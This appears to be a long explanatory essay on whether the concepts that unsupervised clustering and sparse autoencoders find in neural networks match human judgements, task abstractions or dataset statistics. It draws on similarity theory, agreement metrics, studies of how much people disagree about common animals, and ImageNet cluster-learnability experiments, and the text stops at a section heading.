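# Whose notion of semantic similarity do unsupervised concept discoveries recover?

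## What similarity means, and how discovered concepts are tested

Researchers use unsupervised concept discovery methods to find out what a neural network has learned without first listing concepts to look for. At every layer, the network converts each input, such as a photograph or a word in a sentence, into a vector of numbers called the input's *representation* at that layer. Researchers collect the representations of many inputs and run an algorithm that sorts them into groups or picks out recurring directions among them. They then examine the results, and if a group holds mostly birds, or mostly words for relatives, they tend to call it a concept.

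A *discovered concept* here is only a group or a direction that an algorithm found without concept labels. Calling it a concept implies that a person would group the same things together, which is a separate claim and may be false. The question is whose idea of "alike" the algorithm follows when it puts two things in one group.

### Three candidate answers

The groups may match *human concepts*, the groupings that people make or can readily learn. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. Almost any group meets this definition once somebody has named it, so a serious comparison needs judgements from several people about which items belong together.

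Or the groups may follow *task-relevant abstractions*, which treat inputs as alike when they call for the same output, action or prediction. A network that learns to sort letters by postcode gains nothing from encoding the colour of the envelope. (Reinforcement learning has an exact version of this idea, bisimulation, which merges two situations when the same actions bring the same rewards and lead on to equivalent situations.)

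The remaining candidate is *dataset statistics*, meaning regularities such as which words occur near each other or which backgrounds appear with which animals. These exist in the data before any network trains on it.

Freiesleben's example of a network that sorts sweaters from shoes helps distinguish features that reflect human concepts, the task and the dataset. The network could use overall shape, which defines the two classes, or pleats or laces, which people also take as cues. It could use a fine texture that people ignore but that reliably predicts "sweater", and so serves the task without being a human concept. It could also use a background colour that happens to appear with sweaters in one set of photographs. That colour is a quirk of the dataset, but using it raises the network's score on that dataset, so task and dataset features are hard to separate. Freiesleben concludes that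 networks probably use features of all these kinds, and guesses that people ignore most of the useful ones.

Often all three answers predict the same group. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses an image network that had learned to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, and in which researchers found what looked like an aeroplane detector. All three answers predict this grouping, because people have the concept of an aeroplane, spotting one helps to identify an airfield, and aeroplanes appear in photographs of airfields whether or not a network ever sees them. The answers overlap because people photographed things they have words for and wrote the labels.

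Human concepts could themselves be the product of a task. Räz describes work by Zaslavsky and colleagues on colour words, in which a theory based on a trade-off between accurate communication and compression yields divisions of the colour space close to those of several real languages. Räz suggests that a similar trade-off may shape the concepts in a network, but notes that researchers dispute whether the theory describes how networks learn. So a match between a discovered concept and a human one is weak evidence about what produced the match.

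### Similar in what respect?

All three answers depend on the word "alike", which is incomplete on its own. Goodman (2020), in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, the French translation of his 1972 essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", shows this by counting shared properties. If a property is simply a set of things, and two things are more similar the more properties they share, then similarity depends on how many sets contain both. In a world of three objects, any two belong together to exactly two sets, the pair itself and the set of all three. In a world of n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² sets, so by this definition a robin is as similar to a teapot as it is to a sparrow.

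Goodman argued that counting only the important properties does not settle how similar two things are, because importance shifts with context and interest. At an airport check-in, which suitcases are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when. An onlooker notices their shape and colour, the pilot cares about their weight, and each passenger cares about who owns them and where they are going.

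The counting argument is easier to escape than it looks, because it assumes that every arbitrary set of things is a property, which few people would grant. Goodman himself allowed that similarity is definite once a context fixes the respect in which things are compared. In concept discovery, nobody tells the clustering algorithm in which respect to compare its inputs, so the respect must come from the representation, the algorithm's settings or the choice of data.

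In another of Goodman's arguments, one disc is half red and half blue, a second is half blue and half yellow, and a third is half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. Similarly, every member of a cluster can lie near every other without any single property being common to all of them. An annotator who must give such a cluster one name will choose a name that doesn't fit some of its members.

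Psychologists have measured how people actually judge similarity. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, described each object as a set of features and proposed the contrast model:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the feature sets of objects a and b, f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. Similarity rises with the features the objects share and falls with the features that only one of them has. If α and β differ, a can be more similar to b than b is to a.

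People do judge similarity asymmetrically. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to its reverse. When two groups of 77 students rated 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale, with the order of each pair switched between groups, they gave higher ratings on average when the less prominent country came first. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity, the usual measures for comparing representations, give the same value in both directions, so no method that relies on them can reproduce this asymmetry, however good the network. Tversky still thought symmetry was a useful approximation in many settings.

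The wording of the question also affects similarity judgments. In another of Tversky's experiments, students compared two pairs of countries, one being East and West Germany and the other Ceylon and Nepal. When asked which pair was more alike, 67% of one group chose the Germanies, and when asked which pair was more different, 70% of a separate group also chose the Germanies. People seem to pay more attention to shared features when judging similarity and to differences when judging difference. Asking people for the best match may therefore produce different "human" answers than asking the same people which item does not belong.

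Tversky's best-known claim about context has held up less well. He asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, Sweden fell to 14% and Hungary rose to 60%. Tversky argued that changing the third country changes how people group the set, which in turn changes the similarities. But Norway took 26% of the choices, and people inclined to choose a Nordic country now had two to pick from. The combined Nordic share fell by nine percentage points, from 49% to 40%, or about three people in a group of 35.

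Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, tested this rival explanation in preregistered replications with larger samples. They reproduced the shift in choices, which averaged 4.75%. They also asked people to rank all the options, because a ranking shows whether Sweden moved above or below Hungary even if the third country draws choices away from one of them. They found no sign of a remaining effect in the rankings. Some of Tversky's other evidence comes from ratings instead of choices. Students rated neighbouring countries as more similar when the list mixed European and American pairs than when it covered one continent, although that effect was only modestly significant (p < .05). The evidence that context affects similarity is much stronger when the context changes how people interpret the question.

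If context changes which features count, geometry can accommodate it by stretching and shrinking the axes. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, credit Robert Nosofsky's work of 1986 with showing that distances predict human judgements very well once each dimension gets a weight that depends on the context. In its simplest form the squared distance between x and y becomes

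d² = Σₖ wₖ (xₖ − yₖ)²

where the weights wₖ change from one situation to the next.

Born and colleagues applied the idea to image networks. Their data came from people who saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each response into triplets, each containing the two chosen pictures and one rejected picture, and had models predict the odd one out. One triplet showed a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. With a deer as the central picture, the human odd one out was the canoe. A model that ignored the deer chose the dog, since the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. A model that used the deer to reweight its representation chose the canoe, and across the dataset such reweighting improved accuracy by up to 15% over the model without context. But people had judged similarity to the central picture, so part of the gain comes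 from giving the model the question they answered, which illustrates Goodman's point that similarity depends on context.

### Four objects and two clusterings

The most common grouping algorithm, k-means, makes the role of the weights easy to see. A researcher chooses a number of clusters, and the algorithm looks for the assignment of items to clusters that minimises the within-cluster sum of squares:

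J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m(i)‖²

Here xᵢ is the representation of item i and m(i) is the mean of the cluster that contains it. The algorithm starts from some initial means, assigns every item to the nearest one, recomputes the means, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It may not find the best solution, so researchers usually run it from several starting points.

Suppose a network represents a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle with two numbers each: +1 for red or −1 for blue, and +0.5 for square or −0.5 for circle. If k-means splits them into two clusters by colour, the cluster means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Each object is 0.5 from its cluster's mean, so the sum of squared distances is 4 × 0.25 = 1. If it splits them by shape, the means are (0, 0.5) and (0, −0.5), each object is 1 from its mean, and the sum is 4 × 1 = 4. The colour split has the lowest sum of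 any division into two clusters.

Multiplying the shape coordinate by four, so that it runs from −2 to +2, reverses the result. The colour split now leaves 4 × 4 = 16, and the shape split still leaves 4. The objects and the information about them are the same; only the scale has changed. Rescaling both axes to equal spread, a routine step before clustering, gives a tie at 4 each.

The network, the data and the person judging can each determine how much colour and shape count towards similarity. A network that has learned to name colours will probably spread its representations further along the colour axis. Photographs whose pixels vary more in colour than in outline could produce the same spread without any training. A person might sort by shape because shape is a better guide to what an object is for.

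The choice of objects matters as much as the scale. If we remove the red circle and the blue square, sorting the two remaining objects by colour gives the same groups as sorting them by shape, so we couldn't tell from any result which property the algorithm had followed. Real datasets lack many such combinations of properties.

### Why more data does not settle it

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, even with plenty of data, the right description of the world need not emerge without someone specifying it. A representation is *disentangled* when each of its coordinates tracks one underlying factor of variation, so that changing only an object's colour changes only one coordinate.

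For two factors the argument fits in a few lines. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and follow the same bell curve. Plotted against each other, many samples make a round cloud. Now define two new factors:

ẑ₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and ẑ₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

This rotates the cloud by 45 degrees. A round cloud looks the same after rotation, but each new factor mixes both old ones. If z₁ was colour and z₂ was shape, ẑ₁ is a blend of redness and squareness that has no name. The same images could be generated from either z or ẑ, so an algorithm given only the images cannot determine which set of factors produced them. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other.

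Locatello and colleagues' theorem applies to any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density, not only to those that follow a bell curve. For such factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations f that leave their distribution unchanged while making every output depend on every input (∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere). This includes uniformly distributed factors, even though a simple rotation would visibly change their distribution by turning a square cloud of points into a diamond. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) states that even unlimited data would not help identify the original factors. With labelled data, by contrast, simple classifiers that copy the label of the nearest examples do converge on the right answer as examples accumulate.

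The theorem applies to arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues note that the task may still be possible in practice. Real data have structure, and a model whose built-in biases suit that structure might learn the description that people would give. But the data alone do not supply those biases.

They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image datasets, with 50 random starts for each setting. Random starts and tuning settings seemed to affect disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without looking at the true factors. In both the theorem about coordinates and the four-object example about groups, several descriptions fit the data equally well, so choosing among them requires something other than the data.

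### Dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

Clustering assigns each input to one group, but a photograph of a red car in the snow could belong in several. *Dictionary learning* describes each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) write most unsupervised concept methods as the same problem of approximating the table of representations A by a product ZD, where the rows of D are the directions and Z records how much of each direction every input uses. The methods differ only in the constraints they add. If each row of Z must contain a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, every input gets exactly one dictionary entry, and the problem is k-means clustering.

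A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that does dictionary learning on another network's representations. In a standard version it computes

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = c + Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

and trains to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each zⱼ is a *latent*, the unit that researchers often present as a concept, and dⱼ is its direction. The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises activity, so that few latents are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two. Implementations usually fix the length of each dⱼ, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the K largest latents.

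Neither term involves people, labels or the original network's task. The squared error also reintroduces the problem of scale. In the four-object example, a dictionary that leaves out colour has an error of 1 per object, while one that leaves out shape has an error of 0.25, so an autoencoder that can represent only one of them would keep colour.

Rocchi and colleagues point out that many different dictionaries can reconstruct the same representations equally well. Small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or random initialization can give very different directions with about the same reconstruction error, so low error is weak evidence that the latents are meaningful.

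### Scores for agreement

Three statistics do most of the work when researchers compare discovered concepts with something else.

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares two systems through their tables of pairwise similarities. For n items there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The researcher lists the similarity (or distance) of every pair in system A, does the same for system B, and correlates the lists:

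RSA = corr(a, b)

The four objects make six pairs. In the original representation, the squared distances are 1 for pairs that differ only in shape, 4 for pairs that differ only in colour and 5 for pairs that differ in both. If someone judges by colour alone, giving distance 0 to pairs of the same colour and 1 to the rest, their judgements have a correlation of 0.97 with the network's squared distances. For someone who judges by shape alone, the correlation is −0.28. Multiplying the shape axis by four swaps the two scores. A high RSA score therefore depends on what the network encodes, how its axes are scaled and which respect people had in mind when they judged similarity.

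*Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) compares two ways of dividing the same items into groups, for instance clusters and dictionary categories. The mutual information

I(U, V) = Σ p(u, v) log [p(u, v) / (p(u) p(v))]

measures how much knowing an item's group in U reveals about its group in V, where p(u, v) is the share of items in both groups. Many small clusters push this number up by luck alone, so AMI subtracts E, the average value after random shuffling of the items with group sizes held fixed:

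AMI = (I − E) / (½[H(U) + H(V)] − E)

H is the entropy of a grouping, the information its group labels carry. Identical groupings score 1, and randomly shuffled ones average 0. For the four objects, the colour clusters score 1 against colour labels and −0.5 against shape labels, a worse match than random shuffling gives on average.

*Krippendorff's alpha* measures how far people agree with one another:

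alpha = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the ratings were paired at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, so it can be near 0 even when raw agreement is high. For example, if two annotators judge whether ten clusters make sense, they might both say yes to eight and split on the other two. They agree 80% of the time, but because 18 of their 20 answers were "yes", chance would produce about that much agreement, and alpha is −0.06.

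### Four tests

The most direct test is to compare the discovered concepts with human judgements. It works best when people judge the items before they see the groups, because people shown a finished group can find a plausible name for a great many groups. Räz adds that a set of examples never determines what the network picked up, since where a viewer sees an aeroplane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. The threshold for counting a match also needs checking. Freiesleben notes that one well-known method counted a unit as a concept detector when the image region that activated it overlapped with the labelled region by as little as 4%. Because people disagree, even a perfect model of the average person would fall short of a full score. The best attainable score is called the noise ceiling.

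Researchers can test whether the task is responsible by changing the training objective while keeping the data and architecture the same. If a network trained to name objects groups animals by species, and the same network trained with a different objective groups them by pose, the task has shaped the groups. Clean versions of this test are rare because networks with different objectives usually also learn from different data. Born and colleagues, for example, used three networks that learned from labels, from pairs of images and captions, and from images alone, but the three had also trained on different collections of pictures.

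A related check removes the part of the network that seems to carry a concept, without changing the training. Freiesleben requires this check before saying a network represents a concept, since a unit can respond to aeroplanes without contributing to any decision about them. In one study he cites, removing units lowered performance on individual classes by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

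We can also change the data and keep the objective fixed. Freiesleben mentions a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If we train a similar network on photographs in which snow is equally common behind both animals, any group that depended on the snow should weaken or disappear, while one that depended on the animals' faces should remain.

The easiest test is to run the whole procedure on an untrained network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, but it preserves much of the structure of its input, so images with very different pixels tend to remain far apart in its representations. Groups found there come from the data and the architecture. If a trained network's groups match human judgments no better than these do, the match is not evidence that training produced human-like concepts. Rocchi and colleagues report a similar problem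 with dictionaries. Random directions can do about as well as learned ones on automated interpretability scores, which measure how well a language model can predict from an explanation when a latent is active.

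## How much people differ over the similarity of common animals

To test discovered concepts against human ones, researchers need to know which things people find alike, and they usually average many people's answers. The average is a good summary if people mostly agree. They ought to agree about common animals such as robins, since nearly every adult knows these animals and few have strong views about them.

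Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, recruited 1,799 people in the United States through an online work platform. Half judged ten animals (finch, robin, chicken, eagle, ostrich, penguin, salmon, seal, dolphin and whale), and the other half judged ten American politicians. Each person got one target, with about 90 people per target. Those judging animals saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals and chose the one in each pair that was more similar to the target, for instance whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. People saw every pair twice, and each time they also guessed how many out of 100 other people would agree with them.

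Marti and colleagues conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree about the similarity of common animals. Agreement averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62%. People weren't guessing, since they repeated their own answer 88% of the time.

### What the 50% could mean

The 50% cannot be plain agreement. If a share p of people choose the first of two animals, two people picked at random give the same answer with probability

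p² + (1 − p)²

Plain agreement is the chance that two randomly chosen people give the same answer to a two-choice question. It is lowest when opinion splits evenly, at one half (or 49.4% in a group of 90, because the same person can't be chosen twice), so no target could have a plain agreement of 33%. An average of 50% would also need near-even splits on almost every question, but the data include questions on which 80% to 100% of people agreed.

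The article by Marti and colleagues gives no formula for this figure. My guess is that it is corrected for chance. If the correction is (raw − 0.5)/0.5, a score of 50% means that two people agree on 75% of questions, and the range becomes 67% to 81%. People's 88% agreement with themselves is a raw percentage, so the gap to explain would be between 88% and 75%. Older experiments have produced similar numbers. *Avoiding Conflict* (Kabbach and Herbelot, 2021) cites agreement of 0.45 to 0.66 when people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The lowest value is also below one half, so these are probably not raw percentages either.

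### Counting concepts like species

The study's main conclusion comes from a clustering model that groups people instead of animals, and it doesn't depend on the 50%. For each target, the model groups people who gave similar strings of 36 answers, without a preset number of groups.

The model scores every possible grouping by multiplying two numbers. One is a prior, which is higher when there are few groups. With the setting that Marti and colleagues used, a grouping of n people into clusters of sizes x₁, x₂ and so on has the prior probability

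P = ∏ᵢ (xᵢ − 1)! / n!

The other number measures how well the grouping explains the answers. Members of a cluster share an unknown probability of choosing the first animal on each question. If a of them chose the first animal and b the second, that question contributes

B(a + α, b + α) / B(α, α)

where B is the beta function and α sets how noisy people's answers are. Two people with the same concept should give the same answer with probability (1 + α)/(1 + 2α). The researchers set α to 0.16, which makes this 88%, the rate at which people agreed with themselves.

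For two people, the prior gives equal probability to one cluster and two. Each answer they share multiplies the odds of one cluster by 1.76, and each answer on which they differ multiplies those odds by 0.24. One cluster is therefore more likely only if they share at least 26 of 36 answers, so the model would usually put two people who agree on 70% of questions into different clusters.

With 90 people, there are far too many groupings to score them all. The algorithm starts with everybody in one cluster. It then removes one person at a time and places them in an existing cluster or a new one, with probabilities based on the scores. After many rounds, the researchers counted how often each number of clusters occurred. They found 5 to 13 clusters per animal and 9 to 19 per politician.

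A sample of 90 may miss rare variants, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in a forest. It depends on how many species turned up only once (f₁) or twice (f₂):

S = S_observed + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂)

When many species have been seen only once, others probably remain unseen. If 90 people formed ten clusters, four with one member and two with two, the formula would estimate about 14 variants in total. The researchers used a refinement that also counts clusters of three and four. Their combined estimates ranged from 5 to 50, which they summarise as at least ten to thirty variants of even common nouns.

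I trust this extrapolation less than the clustering. A beetle seen only once still belongs to a real species, but a person whose answers match nobody else's may have been clicking carelessly. Marti and colleagues excluded no participants, and their model assigns everyone the same reliability. *Certainty and the Source of Misinformed Beliefs* (Martí, 2021), an earlier account of the experiment, reports an average reliability of 88% but a median of at least 88.8% for every target, so some people were probably well below the average. Each of them could form a cluster alone, which would lead the formula to add further variants.

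The number of clusters also depends a good deal on the analysis. Martí found 4 to 10 per animal, and 3 to 12 after assuming noisier answers. None of these versions gives a single shared concept for most animals.

The number of clusters is also a poor guide to how people divide among them. Marti and colleagues estimate that two random people fall into the same cluster 14% to 70% of the time for animals, and 13% to 33% for politicians. At 70%, one cluster must contain at least 70% of people, so for at least one animal a clear majority shares one view. For penguins, Celeste Kidd, the study's senior researcher, put the chance that two people share a cluster at around 12% in Scientific American's *People Differ Widely in Their Understanding of Even a Simple Concept*.

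### Feature ratings and overconfidence

A second experiment asked about features instead of similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the animals and politicians, and 1,000 others answered yes-or-no questions such as whether a finch is smart. Each of the 1,000 rated two animals or two politicians on 105 features and answered every question twice. Almost everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. The same clustering model found 6 to 11 variants per animal.

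Marti and colleagues take this as a replication, noting that the number of clusters per word in the two experiments had a cosine similarity of 0.92. That figure is weak support, because any two lists of positive numbers in these ranges would score about 0.9. The better evidence is that people again fell into several groups with stable answers when asked a different kind of question. But as the researchers acknowledge, people who disagree about whether seals are graceful may have the same idea of seals and different ideas of grace.

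People were also bad at predicting how many others would agree with them. They guessed about two thirds whether the true share was close to zero or as high as 80%, and guessed higher only on the questions with the most agreement. An annotator who names a cluster of pictures could easily make the same mistake about how many others would choose that name.

### Different concepts or different respects?

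The first experiment didn't specify in what respect to compare the animals, and Goodman's suitcase example shows how much that matters. Marti and colleagues accept that similarity depends on the respect in which things are compared, but argue that different answers still indicate some underlying difference between people. That seems right, but the difference may have little to do with those people's concepts.

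Suppose two people are given the penguin as their target. Both know that penguins are birds and that they swim. One ranks all five other birds above the four sea animals, and the other ranks all the sea animals above the birds, but they agree on the order within each group. They differ on 5 × 4 = 20 of the 36 questions. The model would put them in separate clusters at odds of more than 200 million to one, because it treats the 20 answers as independent evidence when they all follow from one choice.

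The high repeat rate doesn't help here, because both showings of each pair took place in the same session. Someone who decided early to judge by habitat could keep doing so throughout. It would have been more informative to tell people which respect to compare, for instance by asking which animal lives more like a penguin, and see whether the clusters merged. Retesting the same people on another day would also help.

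Colón and Rogers (2025), in *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects*, ran a similar task with pictures whose attributes they controlled. Each of 41 people judged which of two faces was more like a third. The 32 faces varied in age, race, gender, location and time of day. They used each person's choices to place the faces in a five-dimensional space, then grouped people whose spaces were similar, which produced three groups. In one group's space, a simple classifier could recover race, gender and age almost perfectly, but did little better than chance on location and time of day. In another group's space, it recovered location 91% of the time and gender only 50%.

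The people in the second group can surely tell men from women, but they gave gender little weight in this task. The samples were small, and the groups that Colón and Rogers found for pictures of buildings did not predict people's choices. Still, the results for faces show that people can fall into stable groups because they give different weights to attributes that everyone can see.

Different weights can't explain all the disagreement. In *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*, Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019) asked 104 people whether words apply to particular cases, such as whether a 17-year-old is an adult or a child. They found about five variants per word. This is closer to a difference in concepts, but the researchers chose borderline cases to find disagreement.

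In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tested whether people disagree only about borderline cases. One group adjusted cartoon faces until they looked happy, sad or ambiguous, and 684 other people rated the faces. The raters disagreed more about whether a face was positive or negative when it was ambiguous, but their ratings of how happy a face was varied more for clearly happy faces than for ambiguous ones.

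These studies are good evidence that people differ in stable ways, but I don't think they show that there are ten or thirty concepts of a finch. Some of the clusters probably reflect people comparing animals in different respects, and others different beliefs about the animals. Kidd gives the example that people disagree about whether penguins are heavy, presumably because they have never lifted one.

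### Across languages

All of these participants answered in English. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages. They used word embeddings, which are vectors that an algorithm computes from the contexts in which words occur, mostly in Wikipedia. To compare "beautiful" in English and French, for example, they found the word's nearest neighbours in English and correlated its similarities to those neighbours with the corresponding similarities between the French translations. They then repeated this starting from French and averaged the two correlations.

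Number words, words for periods of time and common kinship terms aligned best, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "water" 0.28 and "feather" 0.12. Concrete words did not align better than abstract ones. Languages aligned more closely when their speakers had more similar cultures, even after controlling for geography and shared history.

Embeddings also vary with the texts they are trained on, so these scores need a baseline. When Thompson and colleagues compared English embeddings from two different collections of text, the average score was only 0.53, so "dog" at 0.37 looks fairly well aligned. The scores also correlated only modestly with people's ratings of how similar translations are (0.33 for Dutch and English). They are dataset statistics that measure how people write about dogs, and only indirectly which animals people find alike.

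Lewis et al. (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, studied 35 languages and found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones. They also found less variation within a domain than between domains. If this second finding holds for individuals, a test that compares animals only with other animals would miss some of the disagreement.

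### What the average hides

*Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared a model of the average person with models of individuals. The study used data from eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs in a brain scanner and had arranged 100 of them inside a circle, with similar ones close together. It also used a *brain encoding model* for each person, a network that predicts how that person's visual cortex responds to a picture.

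A person's arrangement of the photographs correlated weakly with the similarities between their measured brain responses (0.15) and slightly more strongly with those between the predicted responses (0.20). Across the 28 possible pairs of people, the similarity of two people's arrangements was not significantly related to the similarity of their patterns of brain response.

They next retrained the brain models to match DreamSim, an image model built to reproduce the similarity judgements of people in general. The average correlation with each person's own arrangement rose from 0.19 to 0.29, but the retrained models still did not reflect which people made similar judgements (−0.10). The researchers then made a personal version of DreamSim for each person by weighting its 1,792 coordinates to fit that person's arrangement. This is the weighted distance from Nosofsky's theory, with weights that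 vary by person instead of by context. Brain models trained on these personal versions had an average correlation of 0.38 and did reflect which people made similar judgements (0.51).

Some of that success comes from fitting the weights to the same people's judgements, although the researchers tested the weights on photographs left out of the fitting. Eight people is also a very small sample. But the generic model's results show that a network can move closer to people's judgements on average without capturing how they differ.

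Average ratings can be stable even when people disagree. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.4, the average ratings of two separate groups of 30 correlate at about 0.95, by the standard formula for the reliability of averages. Averaging cancels out individual differences, whether they come from noise or from two coherent points of view.

Suppose half of all people judge penguins by the bird ranking above and half by the swimmer ranking. The averaged answers show an even split whenever the choice is between a bird and a sea animal, although no individual is evenly split. A network that follows the bird ranking agrees with half the people on all 36 questions and with the other half on 16, for an average of 72%. A network that follows the swimmer ranking also averages 72%. A third network, which picks at random between birds and sea animals and gets the other 16 questions right, averages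 72% too, and it matches the averaged answers best. Researchers can tell the three networks apart only if they keep each person's answers separate.

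## Image clusters from self-supervised networks, tested on people

Another way to compare people with a network is to test whether they can learn its groups, by showing them some members of a group and asking which other items belong. Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020) did this in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, using groups of photographs that came from two networks trained without labels.

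The networks learned by self-supervision, meaning that their training task came from the photographs themselves. The photographs came from ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures. People chose its 1,000 categories, such as zebra, snow leopard and manhole cover, and labelled the pictures. Neither network was trained on the labels, so researchers can use them as one human grouping to compare with the networks' own.

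### How the networks formed their clusters

SeLa, short for self-labelling, learns clusters and representations together. It trains a network to predict each picture's current cluster, reassigns pictures to clusters that match its predictions, and repeats. The network could predict perfectly if every picture were in the same cluster, so SeLa keeps the clusters equal in size. With 3,000 clusters, each holds about 430 pictures.

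MoCo, short for momentum contrast, makes two altered copies of a picture, for instance by cropping it differently and changing its colours. It trains the network to give both copies similar representations that differ from those of other pictures. MoCo doesn't produce clusters, so Laina and colleagues ran k-means on the representations to get 3,000, the same number as for SeLa. Both networks used the ResNet-50 architecture, and SeLa also trained on altered copies.

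To measure how closely a cluster follows ImageNet's labels, the researchers computed its purity:

Π = 1 − H / log K, where H = −Σ pₗ log pₗ

Here pₗ is the share of the cluster's pictures with label l, and K is the number of labels, 1,000. Purity is 1 when every picture has the same label. If half the pictures are labeled "snow leopard" and half "leopard", H is log 2, or 0.69. Since log 1,000 is 6.91, the purity is 1 − 0.69/6.91 = 0.90. An even mix of ten labels still scores 0.67, and an even mix of about 32 scores 0.5.

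The formula ignores how closely the labels are related. About 120 of ImageNet's labels are dog breeds, so a cluster containing only dogs, with an equal share of each breed, would score 0.31. That is about as low as the least pure clusters from either network, even though most people would consider it a good group of dogs.

### Choosing the picture that belongs

On each question, people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk saw ten random pictures from a cluster and chose which of two further pictures belonged with them. One of the two came from the same cluster. The other, the distractor, was either drawn at random from elsewhere in ImageNet or taken from the nearest cluster, meaning the one with the closest average representation. For each network and purity band, the researchers chose ten clusters, made 20 questions for each and collected three answers per question, so each percentage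 below is based on 600 answers. The last two columns come from a version of the test that replaced the ten pictures with a written description.

| Purity | Equally common labels that would give it | Random distractor: SeLa / MoCo | Nearest-cluster distractor: SeLa / MoCo | Written description: SeLa | Written description: MoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 63–126 | 71.8 / 89.8 | 55.3 / 56.8 | 84.2 | 78.3 |
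| 0.4–0.5 | 32–63 | 94.2 / 93.8 | 60.0 / 63.2 | 95.3 | 95.0 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 16–32 | 97.2 / 96.5 | 71.8 / 62.5 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8–16 | 99.7 / 98.8 | 63.2 / 64.7 | 97.0 | 96.3 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4–8 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 65.3 / 63.5 | 95.8 | 98.0 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 2–4 | 99.8 / 99.5 | 63.8 / 64.3 | 99.0 | 97.8 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 1–2 | 98.8 / 99.2 | 72.2 / 74.8 | 98.8 | 98.5 |

With random distractors, people struggled only with the least pure clusters, which often held blurry or grainy photographs. On the purer clusters they scored above 93%, not far below the 99.0% they reached on 20 of ImageNet's own categories. In the lowest purity band, the gap between SeLa's 71.8% and MoCo's 89.8% is less reliable than one would expect from 600 answers, because they cover only ten clusters per network. If people either understood a cluster completely or guessed, they understood about four of SeLa's ten and eight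 of MoCo's.

When distractors came from the nearest cluster, accuracy fell to between 55% and 75%, where guessing gives 50%. Participants also agreed with each other less. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was at least 0.86 with random distractors in every band except the lowest, but 0.07 to 0.52 with distractors from the nearest cluster.

The agreement scores help explain the low accuracy. For SeLa's clusters with purity between 0.8 and 0.9, people were right 63.8% of the time and their agreement (alpha) was 0.22. If each person had an independent 63.8% chance of being right on every question, alpha would be only about 0.08. If 28% of the questions were obvious to everyone and people guessed on the rest, accuracy would be about the same and alpha would be 0.28. The measured alpha is closer to the second figure, so people probably saw a clear difference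 on some questions and none on most.

A cluster can score low here and still be meaningful. There are three times as many clusters as labels, so neighbouring clusters often show the same kind of thing, and Laina and colleagues note that some pure, easily recognised clusters scored low for this reason. But people usually couldn't see why the boundary between two neighbours fell where it did. It is hard to know how bad 64% is, because ImageNet's own categories weren't tested with near distractors. People might also have to guess there, for example between two similar breeds of terrier after seeing ten pictures of one.

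The high scores with random distractors are also easy to overinterpret. About 12% of ImageNet's categories are dog breeds, so for a cluster of brown dogs lying on beds, a random distractor shows something other than a dog about 88% of the time. Someone who noticed only that the ten pictures show dogs would get all those questions right, guess on the others, and score about 94%.

### Learning a concept or already having it

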